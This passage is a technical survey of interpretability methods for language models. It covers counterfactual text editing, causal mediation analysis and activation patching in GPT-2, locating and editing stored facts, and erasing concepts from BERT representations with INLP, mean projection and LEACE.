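Ross, Marasović and Peters (2020), in *Explaining NLP Models via Minimal Contrastive Editing (MiCE)*, automated the search for small edits. Given a classifier f, a text x and a different prediction y_c, MiCE looks for an edited text e(x) such that f(e(x)) = y_c. It first trains T5, a Google language model that can already fill gaps in text, to restore missing words using the correct or predicted label as well as the surrounding text. MiCE then hides the words in x to which f is most sensitive, gives T5 the label y_c, has it fill the gaps, and runs f on the results. It tries smaller and larger gaps, keeps the most promising candidates and stops when the prediction changes.

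On IMDb reviews, MiCE changed every prediction of a classifier built on RoBERTa, a successor to BERT. Its edits averaged 17% of the review's length. Without the training step they averaged 36%, so the size of an edit depends on the search as well as the classifier. Ross and colleagues note that MiCE isn't guaranteed to find the smallest edit that changes the prediction. It is also slow, taking about 15 seconds per review.

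MiCE changed the rating at the end of one enthusiastic review from "7/10" to "4/10" and left the praise as it was, and the classifier's prediction became negative. Ross and colleagues then examined 902 very small edits and found that MiCE tended to remove low ratings and insert high ones to get a positive prediction, and did the reverse to get a negative one. They conclude that the classifier may ignore the rest of a review when the review contains a rating.

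The main attraction of searching for edits is that it can reveal things about a classifier that nobody had to guess in advance. But the search continues until an edit changes the prediction, so a successful edit shows only that a particular change was enough for a particular text. To measure the causal concept effect, researchers instead choose the concept first and count every result, including cases where the prediction does not change.

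In *Polyjuice*, Wu, Ribeiro and colleagues (2021) trained a more general rewriter by fine-tuning GPT-2 on pairs of sentences from existing datasets of edited text. The user can choose where to edit and what kind of change to make. *Improving Classifier Robustness through Active Generation of Pairwise Counterfactuals* (2023) lists eight kinds, including negation, deletion and changed quantifiers.

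Polyjuice generates its sentences without using the classifier under study. According to *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021), a survey, its developers then select the sentences that change the prediction most to serve as explanations. This selection helps find weaknesses, but averaging over the selected sentences would exaggerate the classifier's sensitivity. Polyjuice also needs pairs of original and edited sentences to learn from, which many tasks lack, according to *TIGTEC* (2023).

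### Unnatural text and entangled concepts

If an edited text is unlike anything in the model's training data, the prediction may change because the text is odd. Some of the variants Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola generated were barely English, such as "Students said attended navigate to work as deep". *Flexible text generation for counterfactual fairness probing* (2022) reports that some Polyjuice sentences still contained the markers "BLANK" or "EMPTY".

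The problem also depends on the model. Most of the text classifiers in LIME's original tests treated a text as an unordered collection of words, so deleting a few still left an ordinary input. A Transformer takes word order into account, so deleting words gives it a broken sentence. Tests that judge an explanation by deleting the words it ranks highest have the same weakness.

Ross and colleagues checked for unnatural text by having T5 predict each word of the original and edited reviews. Its average error was almost the same for both (a ratio of 0.98). This is reassuring, but a version of T5 also wrote the edits, and T5 may be better at predicting text like its own.

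A fluent rewrite can still differ from the original in more ways than intended, as in Feder and colleagues' example of an article rewritten about a different politician. Changing the topic is even harder. Swapping word pairs from a list cannot turn an article about a political speech into one about a football match, because almost every sentence would have to change, along with the adjectives, the people and perhaps the tone.

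Small edits are unsuitable for some concepts. Howard, Singer and colleagues (2022) argue in *NeuroCounterfactuals* that such edits also tend to produce simplistic changes, so they generate looser rewrites that read more naturally. They wanted the rewrites for training data, where variety helps, but in an explanation every additional difference between the original and the rewrite is another possible cause of the change in prediction.

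Gat, Calderon and colleagues (2023), in *Faithful Explanations of Black-Box NLP Models Using LLM-Generated Counterfactuals*, decide what an edit should leave unchanged by drawing a diagram of which concepts influence which. The edit must hold confounders fixed. It may change the consequences of the edited concept if the researcher wants the total effect, but must hold them fixed too if the researcher wants only the direct effect. They then prompt a large language model to rewrite the text to meet these requirements.

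A rewrite that once took a crowd worker five minutes now takes a prompt to a language model, which can also alter a concept that runs through a whole text. Gat and colleagues checked explanations made this way against restaurant reviews that people had rewritten for the benchmark *CEBaB* (2022). In 2023 they still considered the models too slow and expensive for explaining predictions in real time or in very large numbers. Instead of generating a rewrite, they also searched for an existing text that differed from the original in the chosen concept but resembled it in the others, and this was up to 1,000 times faster. The researcher still needs a correct causal diagram, and a language model may change more than the chosen concept even when instructed not to.

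Even a perfect pair of texts can't show where in the network an effect arises. If the two predictions are the same, the network may not use gender at all, or it may contain components that respond to gender in opposite directions and cancel out.

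## Measuring which components carry an effect: causal mediation analysis

Causal mediation analysis identifies which components of a network carry the effect of an input edit on the prediction. The researcher runs the network on the edited text, records each component's new value, and then inserts these values, one component at a time, into a run on the original text. If inserting a component's new value changes the prediction, that component carries part of the effect.

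### Direct and indirect effects

In 2001 Pearl explained mediation with the example of a drug that gives some patients headaches. Those patients take aspirin, which has its own effect on the disease. The drug affects the disease by two routes, directly and through the aspirin, which is the mediator.

The direct effect is the change in health if patients took the drug but only as much aspirin as they would have taken without it. The indirect effect is the change if they did not take the drug but took as much aspirin as they would have taken with it. Researchers can't observe either situation in a clinical trial.

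With a network, researchers can compute both. Vig and colleagues put the prompt in the place of the drug, a neuron or attention head in the place of the aspirin, and the model's prediction in the place of the patient's health. They studied gender bias and measured it for a prompt u as a ratio:

y(u) = P(anti-stereotypical word | u) / P(stereotypical word | u)

After "The nurse said that", the model gave "he" a probability of about 3.1% and "she" about 22.4%, so y, the ratio of "he" to "she", was about 0.14. A model with no preference would have a ratio of 1. Replacing "nurse" with "man" raised "he" to 31.5% and lowered "she" to 2.4%, a ratio of 13.1. The total effect is the proportional change in y, 13.1 / 0.14 − 1, or about 92.6.

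Let u′ be the edited prompt, and let y(u, z(u′)) be the ratio on the original prompt when a researcher holds component z at the value it has on the edited one. Averaged over prompts, the three effects are:

- Total effect: TE = E[y(u′) / y(u) − 1]
- Natural direct effect: NDE = E[y(u′, z(u)) / y(u) − 1]
- Natural indirect effect: NIE = E[y(u, z(u′)) / y(u) − 1]

They are "natural" effects because the component always takes a value that it would have on one of the two prompts. To find the indirect effect of one neuron in the example, a researcher would:

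1. Run the model on "The man said that" and record the neuron's activation at "man".
2. Run it on "The nurse said that", but set the neuron to the recorded activation at "nurse".
3. Let the rest of the network compute as usual, and calculate the new ratio of "he" to "she".

If the ratio rose from 0.14 to 0.21, the neuron's indirect effect would be 0.5. Measuring the direct effect requires the reverse arrangement, with "man" in the prompt and the neuron held at its value for "nurse".

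The indirect effect is a narrower measurement than the effect of disabling a neuron. A neuron with the same activation for "nurse" and "man" has an indirect effect of zero, even if the model can't write a sensible sentence without it.

### The gender-bias study

Vig and colleagues tested GPT-2 in five sizes, from 82 million to about 1.6 billion parameters. To study neurons, they combined 17 templates with 169 professions to make 2,873 prompts. They replaced each profession with "man" or "woman", whichever went against the profession's gender stereotype.

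To study attention heads, Vig and colleagues used sentences from Winobias and Winogender, two datasets for testing whether a system relies on stereotypes to decide whom a pronoun refers to. One prompt was "The nurse examined the farmer for injuries because she". The continuation "was caring" implies that "she" is the nurse, while "was screaming" implies that she is the farmer. They changed "she" to "he" and measured how much of the change's effect on the model's predictions passed through each head's attention from the pronoun to the earlier words.

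On the profession prompts, the total effect was 112.3 in GPT-2 small and 0.12 in the same network with random weights, so almost all of it came from training. Across the five model sizes, from smallest to largest, the effect was 130.9, 112.3, 116.0, 96.9 and 225.2. On Winobias it mostly grew with size, from 0.12 to 1.05. Vig and colleagues conclude that larger models are more sensitive to gender bias, but on the profession prompts only the largest model had a clearly larger effect than the others.

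The total effect depends both on the model's bias and on how strongly "man" or "woman" changes its predictions. A model with no preference after "nurse" but a ratio of 13.1 after "man" would have a total effect of 12.1. The average also gives heavy weight to prompts with a very low starting ratio. In GPT-2 small, the effect was 129.4 for stereotypically female professions and 15.2 for stereotypically male ones.

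Vig and colleagues calculated the Winobias figures after dropping sentences with a negative total effect and the lowest quarter of those with a positive one, which left 87 of 160 for GPT-2 small. This filtering raised GPT-2 small's total effect from 0.115 to 0.249, and the smallest model's from 0.012 to 0.118. The results may not hold for the whole dataset, though it makes sense to look for the heads that carry an effect in sentences that show one.

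### Whether the effects are sparse

Vig and colleagues describe gender bias as sparse, synergistic and decomposable, where sparse means that few components carry most of the effect. In GPT-2 small, they started with the head that had the largest indirect effect and kept adding the head that most increased the joint effect. Ten of the 144 heads were enough to match the effect of changing all of them, and the first six came from layers 4 and 5. In the other model sizes they tested, 6–8% of heads were enough on Winobias and 4–5% on Winogender.

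The heads that causal mediation analysis identified also behaved plausibly. In one Winobias sentence, head 10 in layer 5 attended from the pronoun to the stereotypical candidate, while another head attended to the other candidate. Vig had already linked the layer 5 head to pronouns in 2019 by inspecting its attention patterns.

However, ten heads can match the effect of all 144 even when some of the other 134 also matter, because their effects can cancel out. For example, if three heads have additive effects of 6, 4 and −4, the first alone matches their joint effect of 6. Vig and colleagues report that many heads did reduce the effect, so some of the remaining heads may have cancelled each other out.

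About 4% of neurons were enough to match the joint effect of all neurons, and 57% of those were in the word embeddings (the vectors the network starts from) or the first layer. The method guarantees part of this pattern, because replacing the whole embedding of "nurse" with that of "man" is the same as editing the word, so the embeddings must be able to produce the entire effect. The smaller rise in the middle layers is more informative, because this equivalence doesn't guarantee it and the randomly initialised network did not have it.

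The pattern also depended on the edit. When Vig and colleagues replaced professions with "person" and measured the probability of "they", the effect in GPT-2 medium was spread much more evenly across the layers. The researchers suggest the model had not learned a distinct representation of gender-neutral reference, though "they" could also refer to a group of people.

Two other models that predict text from left to right, Transformer-XL and XLNet, had similarly sparse effects in their attention heads. Results for BERT, its smaller version DistilBERT and RoBERTa were mixed. These masked models fill gaps in a text, so there is no single obvious way to score a continuation of several words, and Vig and colleagues tried six scoring methods. BERT-large had sparse effects under one method but not another, and its total effect on Winobias ranged from 0.30 to 0.95.

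They report that larger masked models generally had larger total effects, but this does not hold for their profession prompts, where the effect was 29.6 in the smaller RoBERTa and 1.8 in the larger one. In the neuron results, none of the other models had GPT-2's sharp drop after the embeddings.

### Whether neurons are synergistic

Vig and colleagues call the effects synergistic because neurons had far more influence together than separately:

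| GPT-2 size | Sum of separate neuron effects | Effect of all neurons together | Natural logarithm of 1 + joint effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distil | 6.8 | 130.9 | 4.9 |
| Small | 4.0 | 112.3 | 4.7 |
| Medium | 3.5 | 116.0 | 4.8 |
| Large | 2.1 | 96.9 | 4.6 |
| XL | 2.9 | 225.2 | 5.4 |

Much of this gap may come from measuring bias as a ratio. A language model gives every possible next word a score, called a logit, and the ratio of two words' probabilities is the exponential of the difference between their logits. If each neuron adds a fixed amount to this difference, the neurons' effects on the ratio multiply. For example, if each of seven neurons doubles the ratio, each has an effect of 1, and the separate effects add up to 7. Together they multiply the ratio by 128, an effect of 127, even though they don't interact on the logit scale.

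The last column of the table is a rough estimate of the sum of many small separate effects, assuming neurons contribute independently to the logit difference. For GPT-2 small, the estimate is 4.7, close to the observed 4.0. The comparison is imprecise, partly because the logarithm of an average differs from the average of the logarithms.

Some real synergy probably remains. The embeddings alone can carry the whole effect, so if neurons acted independently, including the later layers should bring the sum of their effects well above the logarithm. In the larger models, the sum is well below it.

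Vig and colleagues repeated several analyses with three other measures: the difference between the two words' normalised probabilities, the total variation distance between the two distributions, and a measure based on the log of a probability ratio. The effects looked less sparse in absolute terms, but their relative pattern across components and model sizes was mostly the same. They did not repeat the comparison of summed and joint neuron effects, where the choice of scale probably matters most.

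For attention heads, the sum of the separate effects differed from the joint effect by only 0.7% to 11.3%, so Vig and colleagues concluded that heads work mostly independently. But the effects on Winobias were small, and small effects that multiply are almost additive. For example, if two heads each raise a ratio by 10% and their effects multiply, together they raise it by 21%, close to the sum of 20%. The contrast between synergistic neurons and independent heads may therefore be partly due to the different effect sizes in the two experiments.

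### When the total effect can be decomposed

Effects are decomposable if the total effect equals the direct effect plus the indirect effect. This holds in a linear model without interactions, but not in general. Suppose the ratio doubles if both a head and the rest of the network respond to the edit, and otherwise stays the same. The total effect is then 1, but the direct and indirect effects are both 0, because each is measured with only one of the two responding.

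For the sum to work, the head must contribute the same amount whether the rest of the network is processing the edited prompt or the original one:

y(u′) − y(u′, z(u)) = y(u, z(u′)) − y(u)

This is the no-interaction condition. *Cumulative Natural Direct and Indirect Effects for Causal Mediation Analysis* (2026) notes that the decomposition fails when the outcome depends on the product of the treatment and the mediator, even if the model is otherwise linear.

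Vig and colleagues compared the two sides of the equation for every head on every Winobias sentence, after dividing both by y(u). The best-fitting line had a slope of 1.04, an intercept of 0.00 and an R² of 0.78, so the condition held well on average but less exactly in individual cases. When all neurons change together, the decomposition is true by definition, because nothing remains to carry a direct effect.

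Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, explain why the condition nearly held on Winobias. The interaction can't be larger than the product of three quantities:

- how far the edit moves the component
- how far it moves everything that bypasses the component
- how strongly the later computation curves between the two inputs

Changing "she" to "he" is a small edit, so the first two quantities are small.

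They tested other edits by ranking attention heads in two ways, first by inserting values from the altered prompt into a run on the original prompt, and then by doing the reverse. Without interactions, the two rankings would be the same. In GPT-2 small, the correlation between them was 0.996 when a singular subject was swapped with a plural one, but 0.603 for the gender-bias prompts. When all the names were replaced in prompts such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to", the correlation was about 0.51 in GPT-2 small and 0.15 in GPT-2 medium.

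Vaidyanathan and colleagues found the largest effect, 2.575, when they restored one head in GPT-2 small to its original value in a run on the altered names. In the reverse direction, the same head's effect was only 0.294, so someone who measured only that direction might have overlooked it. Decomposability thus seems to depend on the pair of prompts and on the network, and is not a general property of gender bias.

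Interactions also make it hard to predict the effect of changing several components together from the effect of changing each one alone. On the same kind of prompt, replacing the values of 26 heads that other researchers had identified as responsible for the task lowered the correct name's lead over the wrong one by 4.75 logits, but replacing the values of all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.68. The other 118 heads helped the model while the 26 were intact, but pushed it towards the wrong name once the 26 had been replaced.

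*Slaying the Hydra* (Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues, 2026) trains a method to search for heads that have large effects as a group, rather than testing every combination. The method patches sets of heads together and, in some versions, holds some later heads at their original values so that they can't compensate. Across five tasks and three models, removing the heads it ranked highly damaged the chosen task more, and other tasks less, than removing those ranked highly by faster approximations. It did at least as well as exact measurements of single heads.

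### Subject-verb agreement

The gender-bias study could compare the model's predictions only with an ideal of equal probabilities. Finlayson, Shieber and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Analysis of Syntactic Agreement Mechanisms in Neural Language Models*, applied the same method to subject-verb agreement, where grammar determines the correct verb. They used six sentence structures and sampled 300 prompts for each. In the simplest structure, the verb directly followed the subject, as in "The athlete confuses". Others placed adverbs, a prepositional phrase or a relative clause between the two.

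Their outcome was the probability of the wrong verb form divided by that of the right one, and their edit switched the subject between singular and plural. After the switch, the form that was wrong becomes right, so the total effect for one pair of prompts is

TE = 1 / [y(singular) · y(plural)] − 1

A model that gives the right form 50 times the probability of the wrong one in both cases has ratios of 0.02 and a total effect of 2,499. This explains why the effects were so much larger than for gender bias. They were between 1,000 and 5,000 when the verb directly followed the subject. In networks with random weights, the effects were close to zero.

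Adverbs between the subject and verb, as in "The father openly and deliberately avoids", increased the effect. Finlayson and colleagues suspect that an adverb is a cue to the model that a verb is coming. Phrases containing another noun reduced the effect. Larger models did not consistently have larger effects.

When the verb directly followed the subject, the indirect effects of the most influential neurons kept growing towards GPT-2's higher layers. With even one adverb in between, the effects peaked in the embeddings and again in the upper-middle layers, then fell to zero at the top. Transformer-XL had the same two patterns, while XLNet had only one. XLNet trains on many word orders, and Finlayson and colleagues suggest that this makes it less likely to learn a separate mechanism for neighbouring words.

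Finlayson and colleagues interpret the two patterns in GPT-2 as two mechanisms, which would fit earlier evidence of separate short-range and long-range units in an LSTM. The patterns are good evidence that the effect passes through different layers, but they don't show how the neurons work together, because the measurements changed one neuron at a time. Finlayson and colleagues recommend testing groups of neurons next. They also tested attention heads in GPT-2 and found no consistent pattern.

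To find out whether different structures involve the same neurons, they compared the top 5% of neurons in each layer. In layer 21 of GPT-2 medium, the overlap was greater between structures that linguists would consider similar. Of the 24 layers, this one matched their expectations most closely, so it does not represent the whole network.

*Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) examines whether other kinds of agreement also share neurons in large language models. Less is known about attention heads. According to *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models* (2026), causal studies had largely not explored whether different grammatical constructions share heads.

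### Activation patching and its settings

Researchers now usually call the procedure activation patching. The more common version in early studies of factual recall runs the model on a corrupted prompt, but restores one component to its value on the original, "clean" prompt. If the model then gives the original answer, the component carries information that the corruption had removed.

Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, tested how much the results depend on details of the method. They compared two ways to corrupt a prompt such as "The Eiffel Tower is in". One replaces the subject with a similar one, such as the Colosseum. The other adds random noise to the subject's word vectors, as Meng and colleagues did in their 2022 method, causal tracing.

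MLP layers are the parts of a Transformer that process each word separately. Restoring groups of five of them in GPT-2 XL produced a clear peak in the effect around layer 16 with noise, but the peak was hardly visible with a replaced subject. Across different group sizes, the highest effects were two to five times as large with noise as with a replaced subject.

Noise may disrupt more than the information the researcher wants to remove. On prompts with two names, the attention heads that copy a name to the output normally gave 58% of their attention to the correct name. When Zhang and Nanda replaced a name, these heads attended just as strongly to the name that was now correct, but when they added noise instead, the heads gave 26% of their attention to one name and 21% to the other. They therefore recommend replacing words where possible, although noise did not always produce the sharper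 peak.

The choice of measure also affects which components are detected. One head in GPT-2 small lowers the score of the correct name, but that name had a probability of only 0.03 in the corrupted run. Restoring the head could therefore lower the probability by at most 0.03, so the head did not stand out. It was easy to detect using the logit difference between the two names, which has no lower bound.

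They also questioned the common practice of restoring several neighbouring layers at once. In GPT-2 XL, the highest effect of restoring 3, 5 or 10 layers together was 1.40 to 1.75 times the sum of the effects of restoring each layer separately. Such a peak measures the combined effect of the group, and no single layer in it has to be important.

The choice of which word to corrupt also changed the findings. Zhang and Nanda missed two or more of the three main name-copying heads in most settings when they changed the second mention of the repeated name, but found all three in almost every setting when they changed the first mention and the other name. The two edits remove different information, so they reveal different parts of the computation.

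Results do not always depend so much on the measure. *Weight Patching* (2026) compares two measures in Llama-3.1-8B, one based on an internal vector and the other on the full distribution of predicted words. Both highlighted nearly the same heads and neurons in a task about capital cities. This is reassuring for this model and task, but it is little evidence of how the choice of corruption affects results, because both measurements used the same kind of prompts.

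Researchers still use carefully matched prompts. *Latent Concept Disentanglement in Transformer-based Language Models* (2025) uses them to find components with specific roles, noting that an easier type of intervention tends to pick out low-level components unrelated to the question.

Patching every component separately takes a lot of computation, so many researchers use attribution patching, which estimates the effects from gradients. The estimate assumes that the output responds linearly to each change. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) lists known failures, including effects that cancel out and a systematic bias from the way attention divides its weight among words. Attribution patching also misses any interactions that exact patching would miss.

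### Locating facts and editing them

If patching reveals where a model stores a fact, it should also help researchers change that fact. Using causal tracing, Meng and colleagues found the largest average effects in the early and middle MLP layers, so they built ROME, an editing method that changes the weights of one of these layers.

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested the assumption that edits work better at layers where the tracing effect is larger. They traced 652 facts that GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, predicted correctly, then used ROME to replace each fact with a false one at each of nine layers.

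Edits were not more successful where the tracing effect was larger. At layer 6, the default layer for ROME, edit success had a slight negative correlation with the tracing effect (−0.13), and at most other layers the correlation was close to zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%.

These percentages exaggerate the contrast somewhat, because ROME's average success was over 96% at every tested layer except the last. Most of the variation therefore probably came from failures at that layer, leaving little for tracing to explain.

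But Hase and colleagues also tested other editing methods and other goals, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. Across these, the layer explained 58.5% of the variation on average, which left much more room for tracing to help, but tracing added at most 3.2 percentage points. The relationship was clearest when the edited model had to produce the fact from the same noisy input that tracing uses.

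Hase and colleagues propose that "many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do". An edit at one layer may override information that the model normally adds at another. On this view, tracing can correctly identify where a representation carries a fact and still be a poor guide to where an edit will work, because an indirect effect measures what a component contributed to a prediction, not what it could contribute once edited.

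The same distinction weakens the common inference that a successful edit confirms a location. In *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, Wang and Veitch (2025) studied 16 attention heads that probes had linked to truthfulness, out of 1,024 in a 7-billion-parameter model. A simple edit to these heads improved the truthfulness and informativeness of the model's answers much more than editing random heads did.

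Wang and Veitch then trained the best edit they could find for each set of heads. The random sets often did just as well as the selected one, and both came close to retraining the model's attention weights across all heads. Of 24 single heads chosen at random, five were just as effective. These results show that an edit can succeed at a location with no special connection to the behaviour, so researchers need to compare it with equally well-trained edits elsewhere. They don't test mediation analysis itself, because probes had selected the original heads.

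Later results are mixed on whether tracing effects predict which layers are best to edit when changing a fact. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) studies two models that generate text by filling in masked words over several steps. In LLaDA, the layers with large tracing effects were also the best ones to edit, with a correlation of 0.98. In Dream, the correlation was 0.33, and edits worked across a much wider range of layers.

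The LLaDA result may be compatible with the findings of Hase and colleagues. It concerns the general pattern across layers, while they asked whether the trace of a particular fact predicts how well editing that fact works. Tracing might identify a good range of layers to edit in a model without showing which layer to edit for a particular fact, such as one about the Eiffel Tower.

The layer traced for a single fact can change with the wording. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) traced the Eiffel Tower's location to layer 16 with "is in the middle of", to layer 12 with "You can find the Eiffel Tower in the city of", and to layer 20 with a third phrasing. These are only a few examples, but they make it hard to treat a single layer as where the model stores the fact.

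Some researchers still choose which layers to edit by tracing. *Moir* (2026) traces 100 prompts in each of six models and edits the neighbouring layers with the largest combined effect. In Qwen3, the peak effect moved from layer 8 to layer 14 after training to follow instructions, so even a general pattern may not carry over between versions of a model. The study of LLaDA and Dream instead tries edits at different words and layers and chooses the location where they work best.

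## Erasing a property from a representation: amnesic probing

Mediation analysis measures how much of an effect passes through a chosen component. In amnesic probing, researchers instead choose a concept, such as part of speech, remove it from a layer's whole representation and check whether the model gets worse at its task. They don't have to write a text without the concept, which would be impossible for part of speech because every word has one. It is hard to remove the concept without also removing other information.

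### Iterative nullspace projection

The first version of amnesic probing used an eraser called iterative nullspace projection (INLP). Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, developed it mainly to keep classifiers from relying on gender or race. It has four steps:

1. Collect the representations of many words, with a label for the concept on each.
2. Train a linear classifier to predict the label. For a concept with two values, the classifier is a list of weights w, and it picks one value when the score w · x is positive and the other when it is negative.
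3. Remove from every representation the part that lies along w. What remains is in the classifier's nullspace, the set of vectors to which it gives a score of zero.
4. Train a new classifier on what remains and repeat, until no linear classifier does better than always guessing the most common label (the majority rate).

Suppose that representations have only two numbers and that the first classifier learns w = (0.6, 0.8), which has length 1. A word at x = (1, 3) has a score of 0.6 + 2.4 = 3. Removing the part along w gives

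x′ = x − (w · x) w = (1, 3) − 3 × (0.6, 0.8) = (−0.8, 0.6)

and the new score is 0. A word at (1, −3), on the other side of the boundary, has a score of −1.8 and moves to (2.08, −1.56), where its score is also 0. All words end up on one line through the origin, and this classifier can't tell them apart any more. A second round would remove that line too and leave nothing.

BERT's representations have 768 dimensions, and most remain after one round, including other directions that partly predict the same concept, so INLP repeats the procedure. A concept with 12 labels has 12 sets of weights, so each round can remove 12 directions.

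Ravfogel and colleagues used INLP to remove gender associations from GloVe word vectors. After 35 rounds, the accuracy of a linear classifier at predicting gender fell from 100% to 49.3%. They also compared removing ten directions found by INLP with removing ten that people had picked, such as the difference between "woman" and "man". The classifier's accuracy was 80.7% after removing the hand-picked directions and 54.4% after removing the INLP ones, so gender was also encoded in directions that people had not thought of. However, a small neural network could still recover gender with 85.0% accuracy after all 35 rounds, because INLP removes only information that a linear classifier can use.

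### Removing grammatical information from BERT

Elazar and colleagues applied INLP to BERT's final representations and measured how often BERT still predicted the right word. In their main experiment the word was visible in the input, so the intact model was right about 94% of the time. In another version they hid the word, as in BERT's training, and the intact model was right 57% of the time.

Almost any change to a representation can do damage, so "Amnesic Probing" adds two controls. One removes the same number of random directions. If this does less harm than erasing the concept, the paper concludes that the erased directions matter for the task. If it does as much harm or more, the paper concludes that there is no evidence that the model uses the concept.

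In the other control, they gave the erased labels back. They attached 32 numbers to each erased representation, with a different set for each label, and trained the output layer to use them while the rest of BERT stayed frozen. If accuracy recovers, the loss of the label is enough to account for the damage. These were the results for visible words:

| Concept | Directions removed | Probe accuracy before erasure | Word prediction, random removal | Word prediction, concept erased | Word prediction, labels given back |
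|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency labels (subject, object and so on) | 738 | 76.0% | 12.3% | 7.1% | 73.8% |
| Fine part of speech | 585 | 89.5% | 56.5% | 12.3% | 92.7% |
| Coarse part of speech | 264 | 92.3% | 89.7% | 61.9% | 97.3% |
| Named entities | 133 | 93.5% | 92.6% | 83.1% | 96.1% |
| Start of a phrase | 36 | 85.1% | 93.8% | 94.2% | 97.0% |
| End of a phrase | 22 | 83.1% | 93.9% | 94.3% | 96.9% |

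Coarse part of speech, which distinguishes nouns, verbs and so on, gives the clearest positive result. Erasing it lowered accuracy by 32 points, compared with less than 5 for random removal, and supplying the labels restored accuracy fully. Full recovery in this test is about 97%, higher than the original 94%, because the labels and extra training improve accuracy even when erasure does no damage, as the phrase-boundary results show.

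BERT's mistakes also fit the explanation. With words hidden, erasing coarse part of speech cut accuracy from 78.0% to 4.3% on conjunctions and from 82.3% to 16.6% on determiners such as "the", but only from 42.9% to 34.3% on nouns. BERT predicted a noun or verb for 200 of 12,700 determiners, conjunctions and punctuation marks before the erasure, and for 3,982 afterwards. In one case, it predicted "rotate" instead of "and". Random removal hardly affected accuracy on determiners, so general damage to the representation is an unlikely cause.

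By contrast, erasing information about where phrases start made almost no difference. With words hidden, the drop was 0.8 points, and random removal accounted for about 0.3 of that.

Across the six concepts, Elazar and colleagues found practically no rank correlation between probe accuracy and importance (about 0.09 in absolute value, p = 0.87). This is only weak evidence that the two are unrelated, because with six concepts a correlation would have to reach about 0.89 to be statistically significant. The loss also tends to rise with the number of directions removed, from 22 directions for the smallest loss to 738 for the largest, so Elazar and colleagues warn against ranking concepts by importance. Subtracting the loss caused by removing random directions raises the correlation to about 0.58, which is still not significant. The phrase boundary results are better evidence that a probe can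 succeed on information the model doesn't use at that point.

### When the eraser leaves too little to test

Elazar and colleagues count dependency labels among the concepts that matter for word prediction, but by their own rule the evidence is weak. Erasing the labels left 7.1% accuracy, while removing 738 random directions left 12.3%, a loss about 94% as large. Giving the labels back restored accuracy to only 73.8%. Elazar and colleagues acknowledge that INLP must also have removed unrelated features, partly because it removed so many directions.

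With words hidden, BERT's word-prediction accuracy was 4.67% after both erasure and random removal. Under the rule, this tie gives no evidence that BERT uses dependency labels. It isn't evidence against it either, because INLP had gone through 820 directions in a 768-dimensional space, so both procedures had erased the whole representation.

A later replication supports this reading. In *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025) repeated the experiments for dependency labels and both kinds of part-of-speech labels. When they removed 900 random directions with words hidden, BERT again scored 4.67%, evidently its score from an empty vector.

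In their experiments with visible words, removing random directions did more harm than removing INLP's directions for dependency labels and fine part of speech, so they did not reproduce the original INLP finding on fine part of speech. However, removing the same number of directions doesn't always erase the same amount, because INLP's directions can overlap. With words hidden, INLP's 738 directions for dependency labels removed only 425 of the 768 independent dimensions, while 738 random directions would almost certainly remove all but about 30. The random control therefore removed too much to be a fair comparison in these cases, and this method can't test a concept that needs over 700 directions.

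### Erasing with fewer directions

*Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) proposes a simpler erasure method called mean projection. For each label, a researcher takes the average representation of the words with that label, subtracts the average of the rest, and removes the resulting direction. This requires no training. The paper reports that a single projection prevented linear classifiers from recovering gender from word vectors about as well as 35 rounds of INLP did, and changed fewer of the words' nearest neighbours.

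*LEACE* (2023) proves that, for losses such as the standard log loss, no linear classifier can beat a constant guess if and only if every label has the same average representation. This is because a linear classifier's expected loss can't be lower than it would be if every word's representation were replaced by the average for its label. If those averages are equal, the classifier would get the same input for every label and couldn't tell them apart.

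The method of the same name makes the averages equal with the smallest possible mean squared change to the representations:

r(x) = x − W⁺ P W (x − μ)

Here μ is the overall average, and W rescales the space so that every direction varies equally and independently. P picks out the part that varies with the labels, and W⁺ reverses the rescaling. Subtracting the result from x removes the concept. For 18 parts of speech, LEACE removed 17 dimensions, while 20 rounds of INLP removed 360, and a classifier trained after INLP still scored above the majority rate.

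Dobrzeniecka and colleagues compared the three erasers in BERT with visible words. Each cell gives word-prediction accuracy after erasing the concept, with the result of removing equally many random directions in brackets:

| Concept | INLP | Mean projection | LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency labels | 8.7% (4.7%) | 79.5% (94.0%) | 86.8% (93.7%) |
| Fine part of speech | 14.6% (4.9%) | 65.4% (93.9%) | 71.0% (94.0%) |
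| Coarse part of speech | 73.0% (90.2%) | 86.9% (94.1%) | 90.2% (94.0%) |

With the newer erasers, all three concepts pass the random control, and giving the labels back restores accuracy to about 97% for each. The same holds for dependency labels with words hidden, where targeted and random removal had tied in the original experiment. Mean projection lowered accuracy from 57.0% to 44.6% and LEACE lowered it to 48.2%, while random removal lowered it by less than half a point. So BERT probably uses this information, as Elazar and colleagues had said, though their experiment could not establish it.

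The effects are much smaller than those measured with INLP, however. Erasing coarse part of speech lowered accuracy by 32 points with INLP, but by 7 with mean projection and 4 with LEACE. Much of the original loss probably came from INLP damaging other information in the representation, and removing random directions did not reproduce that damage.

The random control is also easier to pass now, because removing random directions changes the representations less than mean projection does. With words hidden, the average cosine similarity between the original and altered representations (1 means the same direction) was 0.97 after removing 41 random directions, but 0.81 after mean projection removed 41 directions for dependency labels. A fairer control would change the representations by the same amount without targeting the concept. Dobrzeniecka and colleagues report only one run of each experiment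 and note that outliers can distort mean projection, but the gaps in the table are too large for small variations to matter.

LEACE does so little damage that researchers can apply it at every layer in turn, a procedure called concept scrubbing. In Meta's LLaMA 7B, scrubbing part of speech raised the loss from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte of text, while removing random directions did not change it. An older linear eraser, SAL, raised it to 3.24, worse than the 2.90 from guessing words by their frequency alone. Both erasers remove the same linear information, so the extra loss from SAL must come from something else it destroyed, which means the size of an amnesic effect depends on the eraser as well as the model.

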